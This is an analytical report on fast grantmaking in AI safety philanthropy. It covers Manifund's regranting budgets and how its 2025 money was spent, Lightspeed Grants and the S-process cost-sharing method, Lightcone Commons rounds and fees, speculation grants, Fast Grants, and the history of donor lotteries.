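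Manifund made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at Longview, because Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000 and a personal budget would let him support things Longview might not want to endorse. O'Gara and two others of the ten regrantors Manifund announced, Lisa Thiergart and Tamay Besiroglu, do not appear among the people who made regrants in that cycle. They either did not take up their budgets or did not spend them. Three out of ten is a smaller share than at the FTX Future Fund, where more than half of regrantors had made no grants after the first months, but it suggests that even careful selection leaves some money with people who do not use it.

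By 2026 the criteria had loosened. Manifund's appeal for that year summarised them as taste, capacity and dealflow. A later list of candidates replaced capacity with "hustle" and asked for only one of the three, though preferably more. Manifund now argued that quite busy people can be good regrantors if their jobs expose them to good opportunities. It also wanted to invite grantmakers from Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic, who sometimes find projects that are too small or too odd for their employers. Choosing such regrantors makes dealflow easier to get, but it weakens the argument that regranting brings in people whose judgment the central funders lack.

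Like the FTX Future Fund, Manifund found would-be grantmakers more easily than grants. Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)* reports that 15 people applied for budgets in the week after the 2023 launch. Manifund took on two and shortlisted four more. The same update reported less grantmaking than the team had hoped for.

### Budgets, donors and fees

The programme began with about $2 million for six months. An anonymous donor gave $1.5 million, and funders in the effective altruism movement gave most of the rest. Fourteen regrantors received budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each. The donor nominated the people with the largest budgets. Manifund's staff chose those with $50,000 and included themselves, partly so that they would have to use their own website. The regrantors were unpaid, unlike the FTX Future Fund's.

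That autumn Manifund applied to Open Philanthropy for money to expand. At the time, it had two staff members, a waiting list of candidates, and a plan to reward regrantors who did well with larger budgets. The plan depended on knowing who did well, and early-stage grants can take years to show results. Manifund wanted to hire someone to assess grants and regrantors full-time.

Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced the round, but it did not name the donors. It planned to give each regrantor at least $100,000. The dashboard lists the cycle's budget as $2.1 million, of which regrantors had spent $2.0 million by July 2026. That leaves about $3.1 million and 185 grants for 2023 and 2024 together.

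Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled reference site, lists nine of the 2025 regrantor budgets, ranging from $100,000 to $350,000, although its total does not match its own figures. Nanda's budget seems to have been the largest. He gave away about $450,000 during the cycle, so he probably received a top-up or additional donations. Larsen, Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla each gave almost exactly $100,000, which suggests that they had the minimum budget and spent all of it.

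Donors can give to the programme as a whole, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new regrantor. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5 per cent towards its own costs. On $2.25 million that would be about $112,000 if everyone paid, barely enough for two salaries in San Francisco. Other income must therefore cover some of the cost of running the programme. A fair comparison with a foundation's overheads would include that cost and the regrantors' own time.

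### Where the 2025 money went

The 2025 cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and included 146 grants to 88 projects. The median grant was about $6,500, and half were for $5,000 or less. The smallest grants covered expenses such as a student's trip to present at a conference. Six grants of more than $50,000 made up almost a third of the money. The dashboard rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, so these totals are approximate.

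| Project | From regrantors | Regrantors | What the money supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | An existing research organisation studying the transition to superintelligent AI |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | An early-stage AI safety research group in Sydney |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | The existing organisation behind the forum LessWrong and Lightcone Commons |
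| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | An existing organisation that trains and supports new researchers |
| Film on gradual disempowerment | $100,000 | 2 | Development of a feature film about people slowly losing control to AI |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | An existing website of AI explainers and demonstrations |
| Acausal research and interventions | $80,000 | 3 | Research on how AI systems might deal with agents they cannot contact |
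| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | A fellowship for people who want to write about AI |

The first five projects received $865,000, or 44 per cent of the cycle's money, and all eight together received 56 per cent. The other 80 projects shared about $871,000, an average of just under $11,000 each.

Manifund's stated aim for the year was to seed early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000. Of the 146 grants, 86 fall in that range and account for 63 per cent of the money. Most of the others were smaller. But a grant's size is a poor guide to whether it seeded an early-stage project. Lyptus, the clearest example of a new organisation in the table, received three times the upper limit, while many of the $10,000 grants went to organisations that already had staff and other funders.

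Seven organisations that were already running when the regrants arrived received about $805,000, or 41 per cent of the money. They were Forethought, Lightcone, Apart, AI Digest, the research organisation Transluce, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships. Including three software tools that already had users and the team that wrote the *AI 2027* forecast raises the share to 45 per cent. At most about 55 per cent therefore went to new work, and probably less, because some of the remaining projects also continued existing work.

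In 2025, Manifund advised regrantors to prefer local, small and fast grants. It suggested that large funders should already know of an organisation that had raised more than $1 million, such as MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It found a regrant to MATS less exciting than one to a researcher whom the regrantor had mentored there. The largest single grant of the cycle, Nanda's $200,000 to Forethought, went against this advice. Manifund advertises regrantors' freedom to seek out projects, and Nanda wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply, but other funders could easily have found the organisation.

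There are reasonable defences of such grants. Mangla and Larsen both wrote that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders, and Manifund's advice allows for cases where a large funder sees an opportunity but cannot take it, for instance because of its reputation. Nanda thought other funders had simply overlooked the Asterisk fellowship, so he did not have to worry that they had considered it and found something wrong. Where regrantors are right about this, a grant to an established organisation can add as much as a grant to a new one.

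A less flattering explanation is that regrantors who have a budget to spend, but cannot find enough of the small projects they hoped for, turn to organisations they already know and respect. The evidence for this is thin, a single comment by Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research organisation Apollo. When he gave $25,000 to Lightcone in December 2025, about half of his remaining budget, he noted that it was not the kind of thing he had meant to fund. He had wanted to support individuals working on scheming, the possibility that an AI system secretly pursues its own aims.

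The work was divided unevenly, as it had been at the FTX Future Fund. Fourteen people made grants during the cycle, two of whom gave only about $100 each. Nanda and Becker together directed $800,000, 40 per cent of the total. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and Chen made nearly half of the grants (68 of 146) with only 15 per cent of the money. Manifund has no official restriction on subject, and Chen's grants ranged well beyond AI safety, to a sleep experiment, organ donation and a campaign about male chicks. Such projects received very little money.

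Manifund says that a regrantor can act alone, which encourages more speculative grants than a committee would make. In practice, 64 per cent of the money went to the 25 projects, out of 88, that had more than one regrantor. These regrantors may have reached the same view independently, or they may have followed one another, since each can read what earlier ones wrote, which Manifund presents as an advantage. The dashboard does not show which happened. The 63 projects with a single regrantor, which received about $700,000, are the better sample for studying what regrantors do on their own.

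### Donors who choose for themselves

In 2026 Manifund opened regranting to people who want to give away their own money. A self-funded regrantor commits at least $50,000 for the year and picks the grants, and Manifund handles the agreements, payments and fiscal sponsorship. This is mainly useful to Americans with a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts. Most such funds pay only established charities, so an independent researcher would otherwise have to find a sponsor before receiving the donor's money.

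In this arrangement the donor no longer delegates decisions, so the usual argument for regranting, that it brings in other people's judgment, does not apply. The arrangement still gets money to small recipients more directly, and it lets other funders see the donor's grants and reasons.

Manifund also encourages these donors to use loans and investments for companies, especially for sums above $100,000. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has invested $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon through the platform, and lent $400,000 to Ink & Switch, a research group. Each of these amounts is larger than any regrant in the 2025 cycle. If a company repays a loan or an investor sells a stake, Manifund generally returns the money to the regrantor's account on the platform for future projects, and the regrantor does not profit personally.

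Unlike grants, loans and investments may return money to the funder when projects succeed. But a company able to repay may have been able to borrow elsewhere, in which case the donor has achieved little beyond giving it a cheaper loan. Manifund argues that loans and investments also encourage recipients to be financially disciplined.

A third option is the purchase agreement, in which a donor promises to pay for a specified piece of work. One donor agreed to pay $10,000 for three long essays from the magazine *The New Critic*. As with retroactive funding, the donor pays after the work is done, but the two sides agree on the price and the product in advance, so nobody has to estimate the work's impact afterwards.

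Manifund has moved further towards investment with Surplus, an incubator it runs with Mox. Surplus gives seed money and three months of support to software startups intended to benefit the public. *Find funding fast*, a roundup of funding opportunities from summer 2026, reported that Surplus had raised $1.5 million for its first group. That is three-quarters of the minimum Manifund was seeking for its entire regranting programme that year.

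### The 2026 round

Manifund's appeal, online by mid-August 2026, described two possible budgets for the programme. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and top up the budgets of those making exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. The starting budgets would use $1 million to $1.5 million of the smaller sum and $4 million of the larger, so Manifund evidently meant to hold back a substantial part of the money until it saw how regrantors used their starting budgets. It cited its early support for Timaeus, a research group, as proof that one grant could justify the whole programme.

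By early September Manifund had published 34 names. If it raised $2 million, it hoped to give each of them $50,000, a total of $1.7 million, which would leave little for top-ups. This plan has more regrantors, smaller budgets and less room to reward success than the one in the appeal. It suits an organisation that wants more contacts in places it does not reach. But the 2025 cycle suggests that a fair number of the 34 would make few grants, and a smaller reserve would make it harder to move money to the active ones.

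Many of the people on this wish list had agreed, but Manifund did not yet know whether the others were interested. The list included eight former regrantors, among them Becker, Kidd and Larsen, and six employees of AI companies, among them Nanda. It also included founders Manifund had supported early on and people who work in policy, which had received few past regrants. As of late November 2026, Manifund does not appear to have announced how much it raised or whom it appointed, so it is not known whether the programme reached either target.

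For the company employees, Manifund proposed a mixture of the two models, in which they would pay part of their own budgets. It had tried this with a small grants programme run by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI. Manifund reasoned that employees of the AI companies had always been among its best regrantors, with good judgment but little ready money, and that they were becoming less short of money as their shares became valuable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in late November that Anthropic had since gone public.

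Relying on this money is also risky. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose perhaps 80 per cent of their value within two years, and how much AI safety funding depends on those companies. One commenter thought the chance was at least 10 per cent. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who supply much of the field's other funding, also have large investments in AI. A programme with dozens of self-funded regrantors might therefore lose most of its donors at once, as the FTX Future Fund did.

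## Making grants within weeks: Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Manifund can pay a grantee within days because one person decides. A fast funding round is harder because several judges must compare the same applicants against a shared budget and still answer within weeks. Lightspeed Grants tried this in the summer of 2023, with Jaan Tallinn as its main funder. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, ran it. He had already spent more than five years making grants through the LTFF and SFF.

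### What Lightspeed promised and delivered

Applicants had 30 days, until 6 July, to fill in a form that Habryka thought would take one or two hours. They could ask for $5,000 to $5 million. Individuals and projects without a fiscal sponsor were eligible, and the non-profit Hack Club would act as sponsor where necessary. About five evaluators would share a budget of $5 million. Lightspeed promised answers in 30 to 60 days, or within 14 days for applicants who explained why they could not wait.

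These terms were much better than SFF's six to eight months, but less impressive compared with the LTFF's response times. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues put the LTFF's median response time at 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, so half of its applicants heard back before the earliest date by which Lightspeed promised most people an answer. The median doesn't show how long the slowest responses took, however, and people had complained about missed deadlines. One reader asked why anyone should expect Lightspeed to keep its promises when other funders in effective altruism had not. Lightspeed's main attraction was probably a date that applicants could plan around.

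Lightspeed roughly kept its main promise. In late July the organisers told applicants to expect a decision on 14 August, 39 days after the deadline, and they sent at least some decisions on 8 August. They did not keep their promise to answer requests for quick grants within 14 days. In the late July email, sent 23 days after the deadline, they told more than 200 main-round applicants who had also asked for a quick grant that the time for quick grants was over and that any money would now come through the full evaluation.

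Lightspeed had no quick grantors of its own. It relied on SFF's speculation grantors, who could choose to spend their existing SFF balances on Lightspeed applicants. Applicants faced no penalty for requesting a quick answer. In its announcement, Lightspeed asked people to choose this option only if they would benefit substantially, but at least a third of the roughly 600 requests seem to have included it. An option like this will usually attract more requests than staff can handle unless the organisers limit access or add staff as demand grows.

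The requests came to about $150 million, or $350 million if every applicant had received the most they asked for. Habryka thought $15 million to $20 million of this met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. Lightspeed did not have enough money to fund all of the good applications. It eventually recommended $9.62 million, nearly twice its announced budget but only about half to two-thirds of the amount he had already judged worth funding.

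### How evaluators shared the cost

Lightspeed used a version of the S-process, in which evaluators entered their estimates with a graphical tool and each funder decided how much money each evaluator should distribute. The software then followed four steps:

1. Work out where each evaluator's money would go if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project's budget, refund the excess. If four evaluators each give an organisation $1,000, each gets $750 back, so the organisation has $1,000 and each evaluator has paid $250.
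3. Spend each evaluator's refund on the next projects in their order of preference.
4. Repeat, because the new spending may overlap too, until the refunds are close to zero.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have $100,000 to distribute. Both think project A is the best and should get $60,000. After that, Ann prefers B and Ben prefers C. If they gave separately, A would receive $120,000, twice what either of them wanted, and B and C would receive $40,000 each. The software instead refunds each of them $30,000, and Ann's refund goes to B and Ben's to C. A ends up with $60,000 and B and C with $70,000 each, and neither evaluator needs the other's approval for their second choice.

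This greatly reduces the incentive to wait for other funders but doesn't eliminate it. If Ann leaves A off her list, Ben pays for all of it and she has $30,000 more for B. Habryka described the assumptions behind the method as "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an SFF recommender four times, says people can game the method to some extent, but not without making it obvious (thezvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). On Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators can by default see each other's orders of preference. When one funder changes their allocation at the end of a round, the others can change theirs in response, so Ben could drop A too.

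Lightcone Commons also changed how funders share costs. Those who want the same project now split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one funder is giving away $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to get $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. If the smaller funder wants it to get $150,000, that funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

The rule benefits small donors. A donor with $100,000 to give alongside one with $10 million would pay about $1,000 towards a $100,000 project they both like, and could spend almost all the rest on projects the larger donor overlooks. Small donors therefore gain little by hiding their preferences, while the largest donor has the most to gain from doing so because it pays for most of what everybody agrees on.

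### What Lightspeed funded

Lightspeed does not seem to have published its own list of grants. When somebody compiling a record of AI safety funding asked where to find one, an organiser said the team should have published a table, but that this became less urgent once the grants appeared in SFF's table. The organiser also said a retrospective might follow soon, but none seems to have appeared.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announcement for the second half of 2023 lists the grants and attributes all the money to Tallinn. The awards to the 95 recipients range from $1,000 to $493,000. The median is about $55,000, roughly eight times the median regrant in Manifund's 2025 cycle.

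| Size of award | Recipients | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 42 | $0.8 million | 9% |
| $50,000 to $200,000 | 36 | $3.5 million | 36% |
| Over $200,000 | 17 | $5.3 million | 55% |

The largest awards went to Orthogonal, an alignment research group ($493,000); FAR AI, a research organisation ($473,000); a project on AI safety litigation ($404,000); and Palisade Research ($402,000). Many of the others went to individuals, often to study the internal workings of AI models. Three awards totalling $139,000 supported campaigns to pause AI development. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism received $405,000 in total. The evaluators also gave $198,000 to the LTFF, another grantmaker, which would then decide how to spend it. A few awards had little to do with AI, such as $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition and $16,800 for one on the replication crisis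 in science.

The purpose of 68 of the 95 awards, worth $4.7 million, is given only as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". The other 27 were for general support. To check whether a $44,000 award labelled "LLM Safety Research" had achieved its aim, someone would first have to find out who received it and what they had promised.

Lightspeed awarded about $5.7 million in a first tranche, close to the announced budget, and about $3.9 million in a second. Of the 95 recipients, 27 appear only in the second. Lightspeed let its funders change how much they gave after seeing the evaluations, so one plausible explanation for the second tranche is that Tallinn added money when he saw how many good projects would otherwise miss out. About $450,000 of the second tranche was not new money, because it was for organisations that had already received at least as much through speculation grants.

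Lightspeed Grants does not seem to have held a second round. Habryka had expected to hold more rounds and to build his own programme of quick grantors for the next one. At one point, a Manifold prediction market put the chance of another round before the end of 2024 at 30 per cent. Lightcone's next funding round, three years after Lightspeed's, was the first on Lightcone Commons.

### Speculation grants: pay now, compare later

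Speculation grants, which SFF deducts from a later award, give a slow round some of the speed of regranting. Direct grants on Lightcone Commons work the same way. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $25,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $15,000. If the round awards only $6,000, the grantor recovers that amount and is $4,000 short, and the project gets nothing more. The grantee never has to repay anything. Habryka encourages funders to refund part of a grant that the round narrowly missed funding, which makes it less costly for grantors to back uncertain projects.

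SFF's 2023 table lists a $179,000 award from Tallinn to the research group AI Impacts. A speculation grant had already covered $72,000 of it, leaving $107,000 to pay. Apollo Research had received a speculation grant equal to its $490,000 award, so it was owed nothing more. MATS had received $885,000, but Lightspeed and SFF together recommended only about $346,000.

Seven organisations had received more from speculation grants than the later evaluations supported, by a total of about $1.7 million, or 9 per cent of the $18.78 million the two rounds recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the excess for 2025 at $0.59 million, less than 2 per cent of the $34.33 million recommended. The excess is a rough measure of how often one fast judge spends more than a slower panel would. It may exaggerate the disagreement, since evaluators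 who know a project already has its money have little reason to argue for a larger award. The fall since 2023 could mean grantors had become better at predicting the panel, or that they had become more cautious.

SFF uses speculation grants as a filter, which saves the panel time but also lets the fast grantors influence which projects the panel compares. Recommenders can add other applications only if they evaluate them. Lightcone Commons has dropped the filter, so a project that no direct grantor likes can still compete in the next round.

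Funders on Lightcone Commons choose how closely to check direct grants. They can review each one themselves, ask Lightcone's staff to run through a checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying, though he expected few direct grants in the first round.

### Lightcone Commons and its first round

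Lightcone Commons aims to hold a round every three months. Anyone who expects to give at least $50,000 in a round can join as a funder if Habryka trusts them with applicants' information. Funders can read the applications and most of the evaluations before committing money. They can then choose projects themselves, delegate to one or more of the round's evaluators, or bring their own evaluators. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that never applied. Nobody can veto another participant's grant, which makes agreement easier but removes a check on harmful projects.

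Funders' commitments become binding only at the end of the round, when each funder approves their final allocation. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka will bar anyone who doesn't from future rounds. He recommends that funders set aside about 10 hours to choose among evaluators they don't know, or about 50 to choose projects without evaluators.

In July 2026, *Lightcone Commons* listed pledges of about $24 million for its first round, though Habryka expected to make between $15 million and $25 million in grants. Tallinn offered $10 million if others contributed another $10 million. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each. Two individuals offered smaller sums. Excluding Moskovitz, the other donors pledged about $9.3 million, slightly too little to meet Tallinn's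 condition. Although the platform is open to many funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, who were already among the field's largest donors, accounted for over 60 per cent of the money listed.

Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, and Lightcone charges 3 per cent for running the platform. If evaluators directed all of a $20 million round at these standard rates, they would earn $400,000 and Lightcone $600,000. The seven evaluators confirmed at the launch, including Habryka, would earn an average of $57,000 each. Habryka estimates that an evaluator's first round will take at least 60 to 80 hours, though he expects many to work much more.

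The fee might attract good people who would not evaluate grants for free. But it depends on how much money funders entrust to an evaluator, not on how the projects turn out. An evaluator who writes persuasively and shares a large donor's tastes could earn more than one with better judgment. Funders can correct this only by later checking the results and moving their money, which may take years for research grants.

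Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* compares the scheme with the average charitable grant application, which it says takes six months or more. That fits SFF, but Coefficient is usually faster. In the first round, applications closed on 23 August, recommendations were due by about 23 October, and Lightcone expected to pay within another month. Someone who applied a day late would wait until around 23 January 2027 for an answer.

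A reader calculated that applicants would wait two to five months and said this was slower than other large grantmakers. Habryka replied that only the first round would have a long gap, and that later applicants would wait about two months on average. He hoped to move to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Until then, only the direct grants are made within weeks.

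By mid-November 2026 Lightcone had announced that the first round's grants were decided and had published a report on them, so the decisions came at most about three weeks after the target date. It is too early to judge the projects, since most grantees can have had the money for only a few weeks.

Other funders have started using the platform to find applicants. Habryka imported recent applications from the LTFF and Manifund before the first round. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* provides a separate way to apply to a fund that Ought sponsors, and applications submitted there also enter the ordinary round. Applicants who would otherwise write to several funders can reach them with one form, which may save more time than a faster decision by any one of them.

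### Other fast funders

Fast Grants, which paid for research on COVID-19, is the best-known precedent for quick grantmaking. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen set it up in April 2020, with an application that took about half an hour to fill in and a promise to decide within 48 hours. Decisions in later rounds took around two weeks. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), Collison, Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu reported making over 260 grants, worth more than $50 million in total.

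They also surveyed the recipients. Of those who answered, 64 per cent said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 per cent said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. More than half said they spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications. These answers are encouraging, but the respondents had received the money and had reason to speak well of it. The survey also could not show what happened to the applicants whom the hurried panel rejected.

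Fast Grants' results may not transfer easily to AI safety. Its applicants were mainly established university scientists already working on the virus. Their universities had done much of the vetting and would administer the money, so a panel could reasonably decide in two days. Lightspeed gave many of its awards to individuals whom no institution had vetted, some of them without an employer or a research record.

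The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund moves quickly because it is small. Jueyan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It raised about $30 million in its first three years but has not reported how much it has spent. The fund also supports slower work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, names it among the partners in a £27 million alignment research programme. The programme's first round drew more than 800 applications, from which the institute shortlisted 101 for full proposals and announced 60 grantees.

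BlueDot Impact can make grants quickly because they are small. It started making these grants in 2026, for individuals and new projects. By November it had made roughly $3.5 million in rapid grants, averaging about $3,000 each, at well over 100 a month. A mistake at this size costs little, and Coefficient's ordinary process would take about 20 hours of a grantee's time, offsetting much of the grant's benefit. Detailed checks make more sense for an award like Lightspeed's $493,000 to Orthogonal, but Lightspeed used the same five-week evaluation for grants of every size.

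### Scrutiny and reporting

Lightspeed's five evaluators could not have looked closely at all of the roughly 600 requests between early July and mid-August, and Habryka himself thought that more time would have uncovered further good projects. A slower round may not do much better, however. In 2026, each SFF recommender had an official allowance of 30 hours for over 200 applications that had passed the filter, which is under nine minutes per application if divided equally. Mowshowitz says he spent more than the allowance, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time.

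thezvi (2025) had made a similar point about earlier rounds in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writing that in 2024 and 2025 it was impossible to seriously investigate every promising application and he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. SFF's extra months therefore seem to add less scrutiny than the difference in speed suggests. Much of the time may go on collecting applications, scheduling meetings and arranging payments, which a faster process can shorten without reducing the thought given to each project.

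Lightcone Commons reduces each evaluator's workload by letting them keep to subjects they know. SFF's recommenders had to look over every application, and at least one of them had to investigate each. Mowshowitz, one of the Lightcone Commons evaluators, welcomes the change and plans to skip most projects outside his main interests. This should improve judgments of the applications that evaluators read, but some applications may get no detailed reading.

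Lightcone's staff read every application first and give each one several ratings from one to five stars. They also add subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting text written by AI. One reader asked whether these ratings would steer money towards projects that the staff preferred. The ratings have no formal weight, but a busy evaluator will probably start with the applications that have the most stars. If so, the staff have some of a central funder's influence even though they don't formally make the decisions.

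The fast rounds have been less open than some older schemes. The LTFF published details of most of its grants from 2022 and early 2023, although 52 grantees asked it not to report theirs. Manifund publishes nearly everything. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says that funders may choose to make their grants public, and that evaluators may choose to publish their orders of preference and how much of each recommendation was funded. Participants can read much more on the platform, including most evaluations. Outsiders who want to know which evaluators chose well have to rely on what the evaluators and funders release.

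## Pooling donations in a donor lottery

Few people who give away $5,000 a year can spare the 10 to 50 hours that Lightcone Commons suggests its funders set aside. In a donor lottery, only the winner has to do the research. Regranting also saves donors research time, but they first have to find a regrantor they trust.

### From a contribution to a grant

Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, ran the most recent lotteries. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* describes the procedure:

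1. The organiser announces a block size, which is the fixed sum the winner will direct, and the dates for entry, payment and the draw.
2. Donors give money to the charity running the lottery and get a tax receipt straight away. Each donor's chance of winning is their contribution divided by the block size.
3. A guarantor, usually a wealthy donor, covers whatever part of the block the entrants have not bought.
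4. The organiser gives each entrant a "ticket", a range of numbers in proportion to their chance. The guarantor holds the remaining numbers.
5. At a time fixed in advance, the organiser reads the winning number from a public source of random numbers.
6. The winner recommends grants. The charity checks that they fit its charitable purposes and tax law, and it has the final say. If it cannot make a grant, the winner can suggest another.

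The random numbers come from a beacon run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The first ten hexadecimal digits of its output give a number between 0 and 1,099,511,627,775, so a donor with a 5 per cent chance holds about 55 billion consecutive numbers. The organisers do not control the beacon, and any entrant can check the result. In January 2019 a US government shutdown took the beacon offline shortly before a draw. *Announcing an updated drawing protocol* proposed using the latitude, longitude, magnitude and depth of earthquakes instead, but the organisers went back to the beacon three days before the draw.

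The guarantor takes on risk but loses nothing on average. In the last lottery, Giving What We Can offered a block of $200,000, and 21 donors gave a total of $108,577.65. The guarantor had a 46 per cent chance of directing the donors' $108,600 and a 54 per cent chance of having to add about $91,400 to the pot for a winning donor. Its expected gain therefore equalled its expected loss. An anonymous donor won, so the guarantor had to pay.

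If donors give more than the block size, the organiser opens a second block. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have bought $60,000 of a $100,000 block and Dave then gives $50,000. Dave gets $40,000 of tickets in the first block and $10,000 in the second, so he still has a 50 per cent chance of directing $100,000. The guarantor covers the other $90,000 of the second block.

### Research hours and expected value

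If twenty donors each give $5,000 towards a block of $100,000, each has a 5 per cent chance of directing the whole sum. On average, each donor therefore directs $5,000, the amount they put in.

A donor lottery reduces the total time spent on research while putting more research behind the money. If twenty donors would each have spent 10 hours choosing a charity for their own $5,000, they would have spent 200 hours in total, and no donation would have had more than 10 hours of thought behind it. With the lottery, the winner might spend 60 hours and the other nineteen none, which saves 140 hours and gives the whole $100,000 six times the scrutiny. If an hour is worth $50, the 60 hours cost $3,000. That is 60 per cent of a $5,000 gift but only 3 per cent of the pot, so the research has to improve the result by only about 3 per cent to be worth doing. These hours are invented, but the conclusion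 holds for any research whose cost does not grow with the size of the gift.

A larger sum can also pay for things that need a minimum amount of money. In *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016), Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked for the Future of Humanity Institute and consulted for Open Philanthropy, gave the examples of a new organisation and a new staff position.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, returns must be nearly constant up to the size of the pot. If V(x) is the good a donor can do with x dollars, the lottery is better when

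0.05 × V($100,000) > V($5,000).

Without any extra research, entering the lottery and giving directly do equal good in expectation if every dollar does the same amount of good. If later dollars do less, the lottery is worse. Shulman's example is a charity with a budget of $50,000, which would much rather have $10,000 for certain than a 10 per cent chance of $100,000. The winner can avoid most of this problem by splitting the pot among several recipients. This doesn't solve it for donors to a very small field, and Shulman suggested that they hold a lottery among themselves. A $100,000 pot hardly changes the value of the next dollar in AI safety as a whole, but it could in a subfield with only a few researchers.

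Shulman recommended that small donors aim for pots of $50,000 to $500,000. He thought that larger ones risked missing good small grants.

The second condition is that the winner does the research, or passes the decision to someone who will. Giving What We Can advised people to enter only if there was a good chance of this. Sam Deere, who announced the first lottery run by an organisation, noticed that people often entered hoping that someone better qualified would win. In *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (Deere, 2017), he pointed out that these entrants would do better to agree in advance that, if they won, the better-qualified person would decide where the money went.

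### From Shulman's proposal to the last draw

The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Donor lotteries* traces the idea to a January 2014 post by Shulman, which suggested that small donors could gamble or make risky investments for a chance to give on a large scale. But casinos and state lotteries keep part of the stakes, and winnings may be taxed, so his 2016 proposal used a donor-advised fund.

Paul Christiano agreed to run a trial from his own fund of this kind. He first offered a pot of $100,000, of which he would keep 1 per cent for a charity of his choice in return for taking the risk. Eighteen people entered with a total of $45,650. He changed the pot to that amount, which removed his risk, and dropped the fee. The fund accepted nothing below $5,000, so smaller donors gave to a charity that Christiano already planned to support, and he reduced his own gift by the same amount. Running the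 trial took him three or four hours. He drew the winner on 15 January 2017.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, took over the lottery that year. It later moved to EA Funds, which also housed the LTFF, and then to Giving What We Can.

| Draw | Organiser | Pots |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Shulman and Christiano | $45,650 |
| January 2018 | CEA | $100,000 |
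| January 2019 | CEA | $500,000 and $100,000 |
| January 2020 | CEA | $500,000 and $100,000 |
| January 2021 | EA Funds | $500,000, $100,000 and $20,000 |
| January 2022 | EA Funds | $2 million, $500,000 and $100,000 |
| January 2023 | Giving What We Can | $2 million, $500,000 and $100,000 |
| January 2024 | Giving What We Can | $100,000 |
| January 2025 | Giving What We Can | $200,000 |

The pots since 2018 add up to $7.42 million, but winners have directed only $4.7 million, according to Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025). The guarantors presumably won the rest. For example, no donor won the $100,000 pot of January 2019, and the organisers kept the money to help guarantee later lotteries. More than half of the $4.7 million came from the January 2022 draw, in which two donors won the right to allocate $2.5 million.

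The largest pot fell from $2 million in 2023 to $100,000 in 2024 because the previous guarantor did not return, for reasons Giving What We Can said were unrelated to the lottery. Giving What We Can looked for new guarantors, but the last pot was still only $200,000. A donor lottery can run without a guarantor, as Christiano's trial did, but entrants then do not know in advance how much money they might direct.

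The last lottery took place on 29 January 2025. That April, Giving What We Can retired the lottery and nine other projects to concentrate on its pledge. It did not say that the lottery had failed. It offered the documentation and source code to any successor, and had held early talks with EA Funds and CEA. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* lists donor lotteries among the things the organisation will not host, and nobody seems to have revived the lottery.

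### What the winners funded

Tim Telleen-Lawton, a former GiveWell employee, won the first lottery with a contribution of $5,050. His *Donor Lottery Debrief* reports two grants: $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism in 2017 and $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, a pandemic project, in 2020. The first was meant to pay for a staff member to run the association, and he later thought it had probably had a strong effect.

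Telleen-Lawton's experience only partly fits the theory. He came across the Czech group while teaching at two workshops it hosted near Prague, not through a systematic search. The second grant took more than three years, although the lottery was supposed to make it worthwhile for one person to do the work. He also still faced transaction costs, as the organisation handling the Czech transfer charged 8 per cent on sums under $25,000 and 5 per cent above that, so he sent more than he had planned.

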